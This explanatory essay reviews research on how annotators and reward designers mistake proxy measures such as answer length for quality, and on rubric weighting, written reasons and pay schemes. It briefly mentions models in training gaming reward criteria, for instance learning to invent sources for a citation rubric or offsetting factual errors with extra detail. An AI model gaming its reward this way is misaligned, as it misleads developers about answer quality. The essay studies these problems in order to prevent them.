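Drawing attention to the overlap didn't help. Half the participants first had to estimate each plant's overall product quality, which Farrell hoped would make them notice how closely the measures were related. Apparently it did, but participants who had both correlated measures and this extra step were the most likely to say they didn't know how to allow for the overlap (7.30 out of 10, against 5.27 for everyone else).

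The experiment may overstate the practical damage. In the set of five closely correlated measures, the best-fitting weights for some measures were negative, so a participant who sensibly refused to count good quality against a plant looked inaccurate. When measures rise and fall together, different weights also produce almost the same predictions. Farrell couldn't make the five measures exactly as correlated as the two, so some of the effect may come from stronger correlation and not from the number of measures. For annotators, poor weights would matter most in a conflict pair, where measures that normally agree diverge.

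A rubric can have the same problem in the way its points add up. If it gives equal points for completeness, level of detail and accuracy, two-thirds of the points may go to something close to length. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles. It removes criteria with identical wording, because they would otherwise count more than once, but keeps those that mean much the same thing, on the grounds that agreement between roles can signal importance. That argument would be stronger if the roles were different people. Since one model plays all of them, some of the agreement may only reflect what that model tends to write.

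A computer can choose the weights if there is data on the real goal. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 past experiments on an online recommendation service to combine short-term measures into one proxy for a long-term outcome. They treated the measures like shares in an investment portfolio, where it is unwise to invest heavily in two shares that move together. In the rubric example, suppose all three criteria track quality equally well and each has an error variance of 1. Suppose also that the errors in completeness and detail have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but are uncorrelated with the error in accuracy. The best weights are then about 49% for accuracy and 26% for each of the others, instead of a third each.

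Tripuraneni and colleagues also found that the best weights depend on how noisy the data are. The larger the experiment, the more weight should shift from steady measures to those that follow the goal more closely. By the same logic, a rating of factual accuracy on which raters often disagree should get more weight when ten people judge each answer than when one does. Because of Goodhart's law, though, weights that worked on past answers may stop working once a model trains against them.

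### A biased supervisor and a poor measure

Another way to limit a measure's faults is to combine it with human judgement, even if that judgement is also biased. *Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2014) examines this in a mathematical model, using the example of a salesman in an electronics shop who can put effort into selling or into service. Headquarters values both equally but sees only a performance measure that favours sales. The shop's manager usually sees what the salesman does, but cares too much about service.

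Let *a* be the weight of sales in the performance measure and 1 − *a* the weight of service. A salesman paid on this measure divides his effort between the two in the ratio *a* to 1 − *a*. If the measure gives a reading with probability *q*, headquarters' best payoff is

$$U = \frac{q}{2\,[a^2 + (1-a)^2]}$$

When *a* is 0.5 and *q* is 1, the payoff is 1. When *a* is 0.8, the salesman puts four times as much effort into sales as into service, and the payoff falls to about 0.74. The same formula applies if headquarters relies on the manager's reports instead, but *a* is then the weight the manager puts on sales and *q* is the chance that the manager sees what the salesman did. A manager who puts a weight of 0.2 on sales therefore does the same harm as the biased measure.

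Headquarters does better by paying the bonus only if the salesman meets the sales target and also gets a good report from his manager. Requiring both keeps him from working only on sales to meet the target or only on service to satisfy the manager. If the two measures are biased in opposite directions and both are reliable enough, he can end up dividing his effort equally between sales and service.

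This doesn't work if the manager is biased in the same direction as the measure, only more so. Suppose the weight on sales is 0.7 in the measure and 0.8 for the manager. Service effort can't exceed three-sevenths of sales effort, which is no better than with the measure alone. With two objective measures, headquarters could correct the balance by penalising high scores on the more biased one, but it can't do that with the manager's reports because the manager decides what to write. If a bad report raised the salesman's pay, the manager could threaten to write a good one to get the effort he wants.

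In labeling, the salesman corresponds roughly to the model in training, and the manager to raters who like long answers. A rubric that rewards coverage shares the raters' bias, so it would do little to correct their labels. A check for false claims or a limit on length counteracts that bias. This agrees with the error formula: two measures whose errors have a correlation of −0.5 have a combined error variance of 0.25, half that of two independent measures. The developer first has to find out whether the existing labels favour long or short answers, because some newer reward models already favour short ones.

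The model is purely theoretical and assumes that the manager knows what headquarters wants. But raters who mistake length for quality would bias the labels in the same direction as raters who knowingly reward length, so the case for combining measures with opposite biases doesn't depend on the raters' motives.

### One preference, several ratings or a long rubric

A labeling team can ask for one overall preference, separate ratings of several attributes, or a score on every item of a rubric. Recent experiments have compared simple and detailed formats, using the same kind of rater for both. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked 160 crowdworkers to compare answers shown either as ordinary text or split into single claims.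 In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate medical answers for correctness, relevance and whether they mention risks.

| Study | Simpler format | More detailed format | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Preference: 66.9% matched the intended order | Expert rubric: 54.2% | 1.9 minutes per comparison, 4.7 per rubric score |
| Shi and colleagues | Whole texts: 61.6% matched the reference label | Separate claims: 66.3% | 18 seconds longer with claims |
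| Bologna and colleagues | Whole answers: agreement of 0.74 on correctness, 0.71 on relevance | Single sentences: 0.90 and 0.32 | 239 seconds per answer, 460 by sentence |

Length explains much of the overall preference's advantage in the lawyers' result. The better document was the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had the weaker document rewritten to be longer than the excellent one and showed 300 such pairs to lawyers who had judged the originals. The share who chose the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one 57% of the time at equal length, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%.

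That comparison is rough, because the rubric figure comes from a wider set of pairs and may include an effect of length too. The longer rewrites may also have been better documents. Still, the lawyers probably skimmed, because a typical comparison took under two minutes and, in half of the original pairs, one document was at least 595 words longer than the other.

The rubrics had a separate weakness in that documents of different quality received the same number of points on about three-quarters of the criteria. If most documents pass each item, or most fail it, a rubric can't separate good documents from excellent ones, however many items it has. That is a fault of these rubrics, and better ones might have done as well as the preferences.

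The crowdworkers' gain from separate claims is harder to interpret. The reference labels were other crowdworkers' preferences, so "accuracy" means agreement with an earlier group. Shi and colleagues also left out pairs that differed by more than 30 words, to avoid a bias towards length. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the experiment therefore can't show whether splitting an answer into claims protects raters from that bias.

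The physicians' ratings come closer to showing this. Human doctors wrote the shortest answers, GPT-4 somewhat longer ones and Llama the longest. When the physicians rated whole answers, correctness scores rose with length, from 0.78 for the doctors to 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated single sentences, the order reversed, with the doctors at 0.99, GPT-4 at 0.98 and Llama at 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for information. With only three sources, style could explain the pattern just as well. A physician judging a whole answer may also reasonably mark it down for an omission, which a rater can't see in a single sentence.

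Essay marking shows a similar pattern. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores correlated at 0.71 with essay length in a dataset where raters gave each essay one overall score, compared with 0.37 and 0.18 in two datasets where raters scored separate traits. Different students wrote the essays in each dataset, so the scoring format may not be the cause of the difference.

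Rating an answer in parts works better for some attributes than others. The physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated each sentence, but much less about relevance, which depends on the whole answer. Rating only three sentences per answer took about as long as rating the whole answer at once, and gave nearly the same results as rating six. Shi and colleagues likewise consider their interface unsuitable for judging tone or coherence. A team could therefore have raters check facts sentence by sentence but judge relevance once for the whole answer.

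Using several measures doesn't require giving up comparisons, because raters can also compare two answers on one attribute at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), art experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them one by one. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, so comparison seems to help most where the standard is vague.

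How much extra time detailed feedback takes depends on how carefully raters have to read anyway. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who chose an answer and also marked particular passages took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. Comparisons are also not always faster than ratings. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant difference in speed for short captions, which took about ten seconds either way.

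### What a new measure adds

Before adding a rating, a developer should check whether the existing ratings predict the goal better with it than without it. Psychologists call this added predictive value incremental validity.

A measure can correlate well with the goal and still fail this test. Suppose accuracy ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with true quality, so they explain 36% of its variation. Completeness ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with quality but 0.8 with accuracy ratings, so adding them raises the share explained to only 36.1%. Ratings of whether the answer states what is uncertain have a correlation of only 0.3 with quality but none with accuracy ratings, so adding them instead raises the share to 45%.

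*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to process scores, which rate how an AI agent went about a task. In 1,255 attempts, agents wrote software tests meant to expose a bug. A developer would already know whether each test ran and failed on the faulty code, and what the attempt had cost. The researchers wanted to predict whether the test would pass once the bug was fixed and keep failing after an unrelated change, which the developer couldn't yet know.

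The researchers measured predictive accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen good test ranks above a randomly chosen bad one. Result and cost alone gave about 0.83. Adding process scores from the largest AI judge raised this by 0.05. Scores from four smaller judges predicted better than chance when used alone, but added no detectable improvement to result and cost. Simple counts, such as the number of files the agent had read, could replace more than half of the largest judge's gain.

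The gain also depended on which agent's work the judge was rating. It was 0.11 for the weakest agent, whose visible results were the poorest guide to the quality of its tests, and about 0.01 for the strongest. A criterion that helps with one version of a model may therefore be useless for the next. A labeling team could run this test on pairs that experts have already checked, by seeing whether a new rating helps predict the right answer in pairs the team hasn't used to set the weights. The team should include enough conflict pairs, because a rating that merely follows length may look useful in ordinary pairs.

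### Does a weighted total bring back the single number?

Training usually needs one number per answer, so the separate scores have to be combined. Taking a plain average seems to lose little. The judge in Yan and colleagues' study scored five aspects of each attempt and also gave an overall score out of 100. The five scores added 0.055 to the prediction when a statistical model chose their weights, and their plain average added 0.050. The judge's overall score added only 0.030. If human raters are similar to this judge, a developer should collect the separate scores from them and use a program to add them up.

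Combining several measures into a total doesn't automatically undo their benefit. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, participants paid on several measures still surrogated less, even though they presumably also received a single sum of money. But a number labelled "overall quality" is easy to mistake for quality itself, whereas people are unlikely to mistake a bonus for customer satisfaction.

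Raters never need to see the total score, but reward designers usually do, because they use it to compare versions of a model. A designer who looks only at the total is again relying on a single measure. Displaying the parts beside the total might help, but the model in training could still offset a serious fault with extra detail, as with the fever rubric. To prevent that, the developer can withhold all other points from an answer that fails on accuracy, much as the salesman gets no bonus unless he meets the target and satisfies the manager.

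The conflict-pair test could show whether raters make more wrong choices when they see a total score than when they see its components. One group would see four component scores for each answer, and another would see only their weighted total, which favours the wrong answer. The error would be marked for both groups, so the separate accuracy score would give the first group no new information about which answer is right. If the second group still made more wrong choices, that would mean raters were fixating on the total.

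## Would written reasons, adjustable guidelines or different pay help?

A labeling team can also change how raters work without changing the goal or the number of measures. It can ask them to explain their choices, let them challenge a criterion that favours the wrong answer, or pay them differently. Each change has helped in at least one experiment outside labeling, but sometimes for reasons that may not apply to annotators.

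### Explaining a bet to the boss

Bentley tested written explanations on experienced chess players, in an experiment described in SF Magazine. The players studied unfinished games, ten at a time, and bet on whether White or Black would win. Each board came with the material count, which compares the pieces each side has left but ignores where they stand. The engine score is a better guide to who is winning because it also accounts for position. Two of the games had nearly equal engine scores, 4.34 and 4.36, but material counts of 4 and 0. An experienced player should bet about the same on both. Bentley therefore measured bias as the average bet on games decided by material minus the average bet on games decided by position.

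The players first bet for themselves. They then bet on behalf of a boss, who split a bonus among four of them after seeing their bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the engine scores or the results. Finally, they bet for themselves again.

Everyone wrote a few sentences about each bet, and the groups differed only in whether the boss would read what they wrote. Players whose boss wouldn't read their sentences began to favour material, and still favoured it when they went back to betting for themselves. Players whose boss would read their sentences kept betting much as they had before. When they later bet for themselves, they were also more likely to write about aspects of the game that the material count doesn't measure.

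The effect was larger among people who strongly prefer to be consistent, and Bentley found that the distorted bets partly accounted for the change in belief. Both findings fit the dissonance explanation of surrogation. But Bentley didn't randomly assign players to distort their bets, so those who already trusted material more may have both distorted more and recovered less.

Writing explanations clearly wasn't enough to prevent bias, since the biased group wrote them too. When explanations did help, it was probably because they let players defend a bet that looked foolish on the material count. For example, a player could bet on a side with no extra pieces and tell the boss that the other king had no defenders. Similarly, a rater who disagrees with a reference label could write that the longer answer gives the wrong dose. This can help only if someone reads the explanation and can correct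 the rater's score. If nobody reads it, the rater is in the same position as the biased group.

Explanations seem less likely to help a rater on flat pay who honestly mistakes length for quality, because that rater has no unpopular choice to defend. Raters in the study of padding and flattery by Bharadwaj and colleagues had to explain every choice, and they generally did not favour padded answers. But the study had no group that chose without explaining, so the explanations may have made no difference.

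If each explanation takes 45 seconds, 1,000 labels require 12.5 extra hours of writing, or about $190 at $15 an hour. Reading takes less time if a reviewer checks only the explanations for labels that disagree with reference labels. Reading 200 of those at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes. SF Magazine suggests that firms that can't afford continuous reports use reports when they introduce a new evaluation system. A labeling team could ask for explanations in the first batches under new guidelines, when it most needs to learn which criteria confuse people.

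### Reasons for choices nobody made

A reviewer shouldn't assume that a rater's explanation describes how the rater chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies, each compare 20 pairs of AI answers and explain half of their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one the participant had chosen. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases, and their reasons were about as long and took about as much time as reasons for real choices. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

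*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, 2006) compared the wording of the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices in earlier experiments of this kind and found very few differences.

The 91% probably overstates how many people failed to notice the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had chosen, but 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Some may have thought the website was faulty and not wanted to complain. The answers in each pair were also hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. People can easily defend either answer when they barely prefer one.

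The experiment shows that a fluent reason is poor evidence that a label is sound. A reviewer should therefore check the facts in an explanation, such as whether the dose is wrong, and give less weight to how well it reads. Wu presents the result as a threat to the labels themselves, which seems too strong, because participants made their real choices before the swap and labeling platforms don't normally swap answers.

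A team also can't find surrogation by searching raters' explanations for words such as "longer". Wu describes a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Similarly, a rater swayed by length may sincerely write about clarity or depth instead.

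Asking for reasons before the choice might work better. Wu recommends having raters state their criteria before they choose, although Wu's experiment didn't compare reasons written before and after the choice. For example, a rater could write down the claim in each answer that would do the most harm if it were false, check both claims and then choose. This would also slow raters down, and slower responses were associated with less surrogation in the brain-imaging study, although that link may not be causal.

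### When an AI writes the reason

Raters who find explanations tedious can have an AI write them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Meta, describes a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries, 44% of them with written explanations. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take more than 850 hours. Automatic checks are faster. Wu disabled copying and pasting and required a minimum length and varied vocabulary. Such checks keep out gibberish, but the reasons for swapped choices passed them too. A minimum length also gives raters another measure they can meet without thinking.

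If a developer openly had an AI draft the reasons for raters to approve, the drafts could sway the raters' judgments. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models change how plausible people think an answer is. Longer arguments did not raise the ratings more, so people were apparently responding to something other than length. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar problem in screening innovation proposals, where AI-written explanations can discourage people from overruling a recommendation they would otherwise have recognised as flawed.

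If an AI judge favours long answers and writes persuasive reasons for choosing them, a rater who approves its drafts adds little independent information. The developer could reduce this problem by recording the rater's own choice before showing the draft. It could then let the rater reconsider, and compare the two labels to measure how often the draft changes a correct choice into a wrong one.

### Letting raters challenge a criterion

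Some errors come from the guidelines, and raters are often the first to see them. In *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, Wang, Cheng and Chang tested whether managers surrogate less when they can adapt their performance measures. Their 2 × 2 experiment on product innovation investments varied how flexible the measures were and how quickly the business environment changed. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed more quickly and choosing one investment meant giving up the benefits of another.

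UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* illustrates the idea with a car company that measures innovation by counting new features. If customers start to care more about after-sales service, a flexible system lets managers add a measure for it. According to the researchers, inviting managers to ask whether a measure still fits reminds them that it is not the strategy itself.

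After every twenty pairs, a form could ask raters whether any criterion had pointed to the worse answer. Raters might benefit from the question even if they rarely change anything. However, in the 2013 experiment by Choi and colleagues, managers who deliberated about a strategy without choosing it surrogated as much as before, which gives some reason for doubt. Raters may also lose interest if their answers never affect the guidelines.

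Labeling projects can change quickly, because developers keep training new versions of the model. A criterion that rewards citations may work well until the model learns to invent sources. The comparison with opportunity costs is looser. Preferring one AI answer always means rejecting the other, but a bad choice doesn't hurt the rater as it might hurt a manager with a limited budget.

### Flexibility against consistency

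The obvious objection is that raters who change the criteria will no longer apply the same standard. Suppose a criterion points to the worse answer in a share *m* of pairs, and raters who follow it strictly get exactly those pairs wrong. If they may overrule the criterion, they rescue a share *c* of those pairs but also overrule it by mistake in a share *f* of the others:

$$\text{wrong labels} = m(1-c) + f(1-m)$$

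If *m* is 5%, *c* is 60% and *f* is 4%, flexibility raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 5.8%. If a new version of the model raises *m* to 20%, flexibility lowers that share from 20% to 11.2%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why flexibility is more useful when conditions change.

Random mistakes by individual raters seem to make reward models rely more on length, so they may do harm even without a faulty criterion that misleads everyone in the same way. When Wu flipped 10% of the training labels at random, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.22, and with 30% flipped, it reached 0.29. Flipping labels on the closest 30% of pairs also did far more damage than flipping them on the clearest 30%, and close pairs are where raters would probably overrule a criterion most often.

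It is therefore safer for raters to flag a criterion than to amend it on their own. In the example with *m* at 5%, raters would flag 6.8% of pairs. A reviewer who judged every flagged pair correctly would reduce wrong labels to 2%, and could then revise the guidelines for everyone. The team should watch for raters who flag every difficult pair, especially if flagged pairs don't count towards an agreement score.

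### Paying for words when the goal is points

The online workers in Akinyele's experiment responded strongly to the number that set their pay. Economists have studied how paying for only one part of a job affects the rest of it. In *Paying for what kind of performance?*, Jones, Tonin and Vlassopoulos (2018) gave 122 students eight minutes to make words from sets of seven letters, with points for each letter as in Scrabble. The researchers told all the students that they wanted to learn how many points people could score.

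Some students received a flat $7 and others 10 cents per word. For about half of each group, each point also earned 2 cents for a local charity of the student's choice. Only words worth at least five points counted.

| | Flat pay | Pay per word |
|---|---|---|
| Words, no charity | 33.8 | 59.3 |
| Points per word, no charity | 6.69 | 5.65 |
| Words, with charity | 31.2 | 38.7 |
| Points per word, with charity | 6.94 | 6.54 |

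Without the charity, pay per word led students to write many more words of lower value. With the charity, this shift was much smaller. Points per word fell by 0.40 instead of 1.04, though the drop was still statistically significant (*p* = 0.01). The students knew that the researchers wanted points, so those who rushed through short words were probably gaming the pay scheme rather than misunderstanding the goal.

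Pay per word served the stated goal even though quality per word fell. In the groups without a charity, multiplying the number of words by the average points that counted per word gives about 278 points per student under pay per word and 210 under flat pay. These totals are rough because students who wrote more words may have used lower-scoring ones, but the data vary too little for that to reverse the ranking. In labeling, extra labels wouldn't make up for lower quality if raters saved time by always choosing the longer answer.

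The charity result also doesn't show that telling raters their work matters would protect quality. The charity earned more from better words, so students in effect had an incentive for quality as well as quantity. A seven-point word earned 14 cents for the charity, compared with 10 cents for the student. A speech about how the labels will help patients doesn't link that benefit to any particular label. A donation for each conflict pair that a rater judges correctly would be a closer match.

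Pay can also affect who stays on a project. When Jones and colleagues offered a flat $9 with no charity for another round, 61% of the students on $7 with the charity kept their existing terms, compared with only one of the 29 on $7 without a charity. In the groups without a charity, weaker students tended to leave pay per word, and the strongest students had reduced the quality of their words the most under it. A vendor that pays per label might therefore keep its most able raters but get less careful work from them.

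### Piece rates that made workers more careful

Pay per unit doesn't always reduce quality. For *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (2012), Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues hired temporary workers to pack fundraising letters for two days without telling them it was an experiment. One group earned $9 an hour, and the other earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope. The main comparison covered 66 workers.

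Both groups packed about 13 or 14 envelopes an hour, but the workers on the piece rate made fewer mistakes. Errors in the tedious task of recording addresses fell from 0.49 to 0.20 per envelope (*p* = 0.007). The most serious errors, such as putting the wrong address on a letter, fell from 0.034 to 0.003 per envelope. The second result is less secure because a flat-pay group in a related comparison, which shared some of the same sessions, made only 0.005 serious errors per envelope. A few careless workers may therefore account for much of the difference.

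The researchers argue that workers took the piece rate as a sign that the employer was good at checking their work. They tested this in a laboratory game where each worker chose quality level 1 or 2. When everyone knew that a computer had picked the pay scheme at random, average quality fell from 1.5 under flat pay to 1.2 under the piece rate. When managers picked the scheme, and piece rates were expensive for managers who couldn't check quality, average quality rose from 1.3 under flat pay to 1.8 under the piece rate.

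New raters may also assume that a vendor offering a bonus checks their work carefully. But raters who stay for months can learn which mistakes get through, and the bonus may then encourage speed. Effective checks would produce careful work more reliably than a pay scheme that only implies someone is checking. Higher pay alone may not help much either. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues paid another group $18 an hour, twice the market wage, and found no reliable improvement in output or quality. However, these workers already had reason to be careful because they wanted the agency to hire them again.

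Many raters on flat pay have a similar incentive to please the researcher, even though every choice earns the same, because they may lose access to later jobs if the researcher rejects their work. Wu paid above Prolific's minimum rate but admitted only people with an approval rate of at least 95%, and *Arguments that Alter Minds* required at least 99%. These studies didn't vary the pay or the approval threshold, so they can't show whether this arrangement produces better labels than a bonus would.

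### A bonus for agreeing with other raters

A vendor without known right answers might pay raters a bonus for matching the majority, which rewards them for predicting what other people will choose. This encourages care on easy pairs, where the majority usually chooses the right answer, but it can reward wrong answers on conflict pairs, where the majority may be mistaken.

Suppose 60% of raters choose a long answer with a false claim, and each rater earns 10 cents for matching another rater drawn at random. A rater who has found the false claim expects to earn 4 cents for choosing the correct answer and 6 cents for choosing the wrong one, so honesty costs 2 cents. If enough of these raters switch to bring the wrong answer's share to 70%, honesty costs 4 cents, which gives the rest more reason to switch. Paying only for matching the majority would penalize honesty even more, because with many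 raters the correct answer would almost never earn the bonus.

Meanwhile, agreement between two randomly chosen raters would rise from 52% to 58%. Raters who began by picking the answer they expected most raters to pick might also come to believe the longer answer is better, as the chess players did with material.

Paying for agreement with carefully checked answers avoids this problem if the check pairs include enough conflict pairs. A rater who always chooses the longer answer, without reading either, scores 80% if the longer answer is correct in 80% of the check pairs, but only 50% if it is correct in half of them. The team needs experts to prepare the check pairs, and must replace the pairs before raters learn to recognise them. It should also not pay a bonus for each explanation or flag, because that would encourage raters to invent objections.

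| Remedy | Evidence in managers and other workers | Evidence in annotators | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons that a reviewer reads | Bentley: less distortion and surrogation when the boss read them | Indirect; in Wu, people readily defended choices they hadn't made | Writing time for every explained label, plus review | Persuasive reasons hide bad labels, or an AI writes them |
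| Freedom to flag or amend a criterion | *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*: less surrogation in changing conditions | No direct test in these studies | A reviewer for flagged pairs and regular revisions | Raters apply different standards |
| Flat pay, with any bonus tied to checked answers | Jones and colleagues and Al-Ubaydli and colleagues: paying for quantity can lower or raise quality | No direct comparison of pay schemes in these studies | Experts to prepare and replace check pairs | Check pairs that favour long answers reward the same shortcut |
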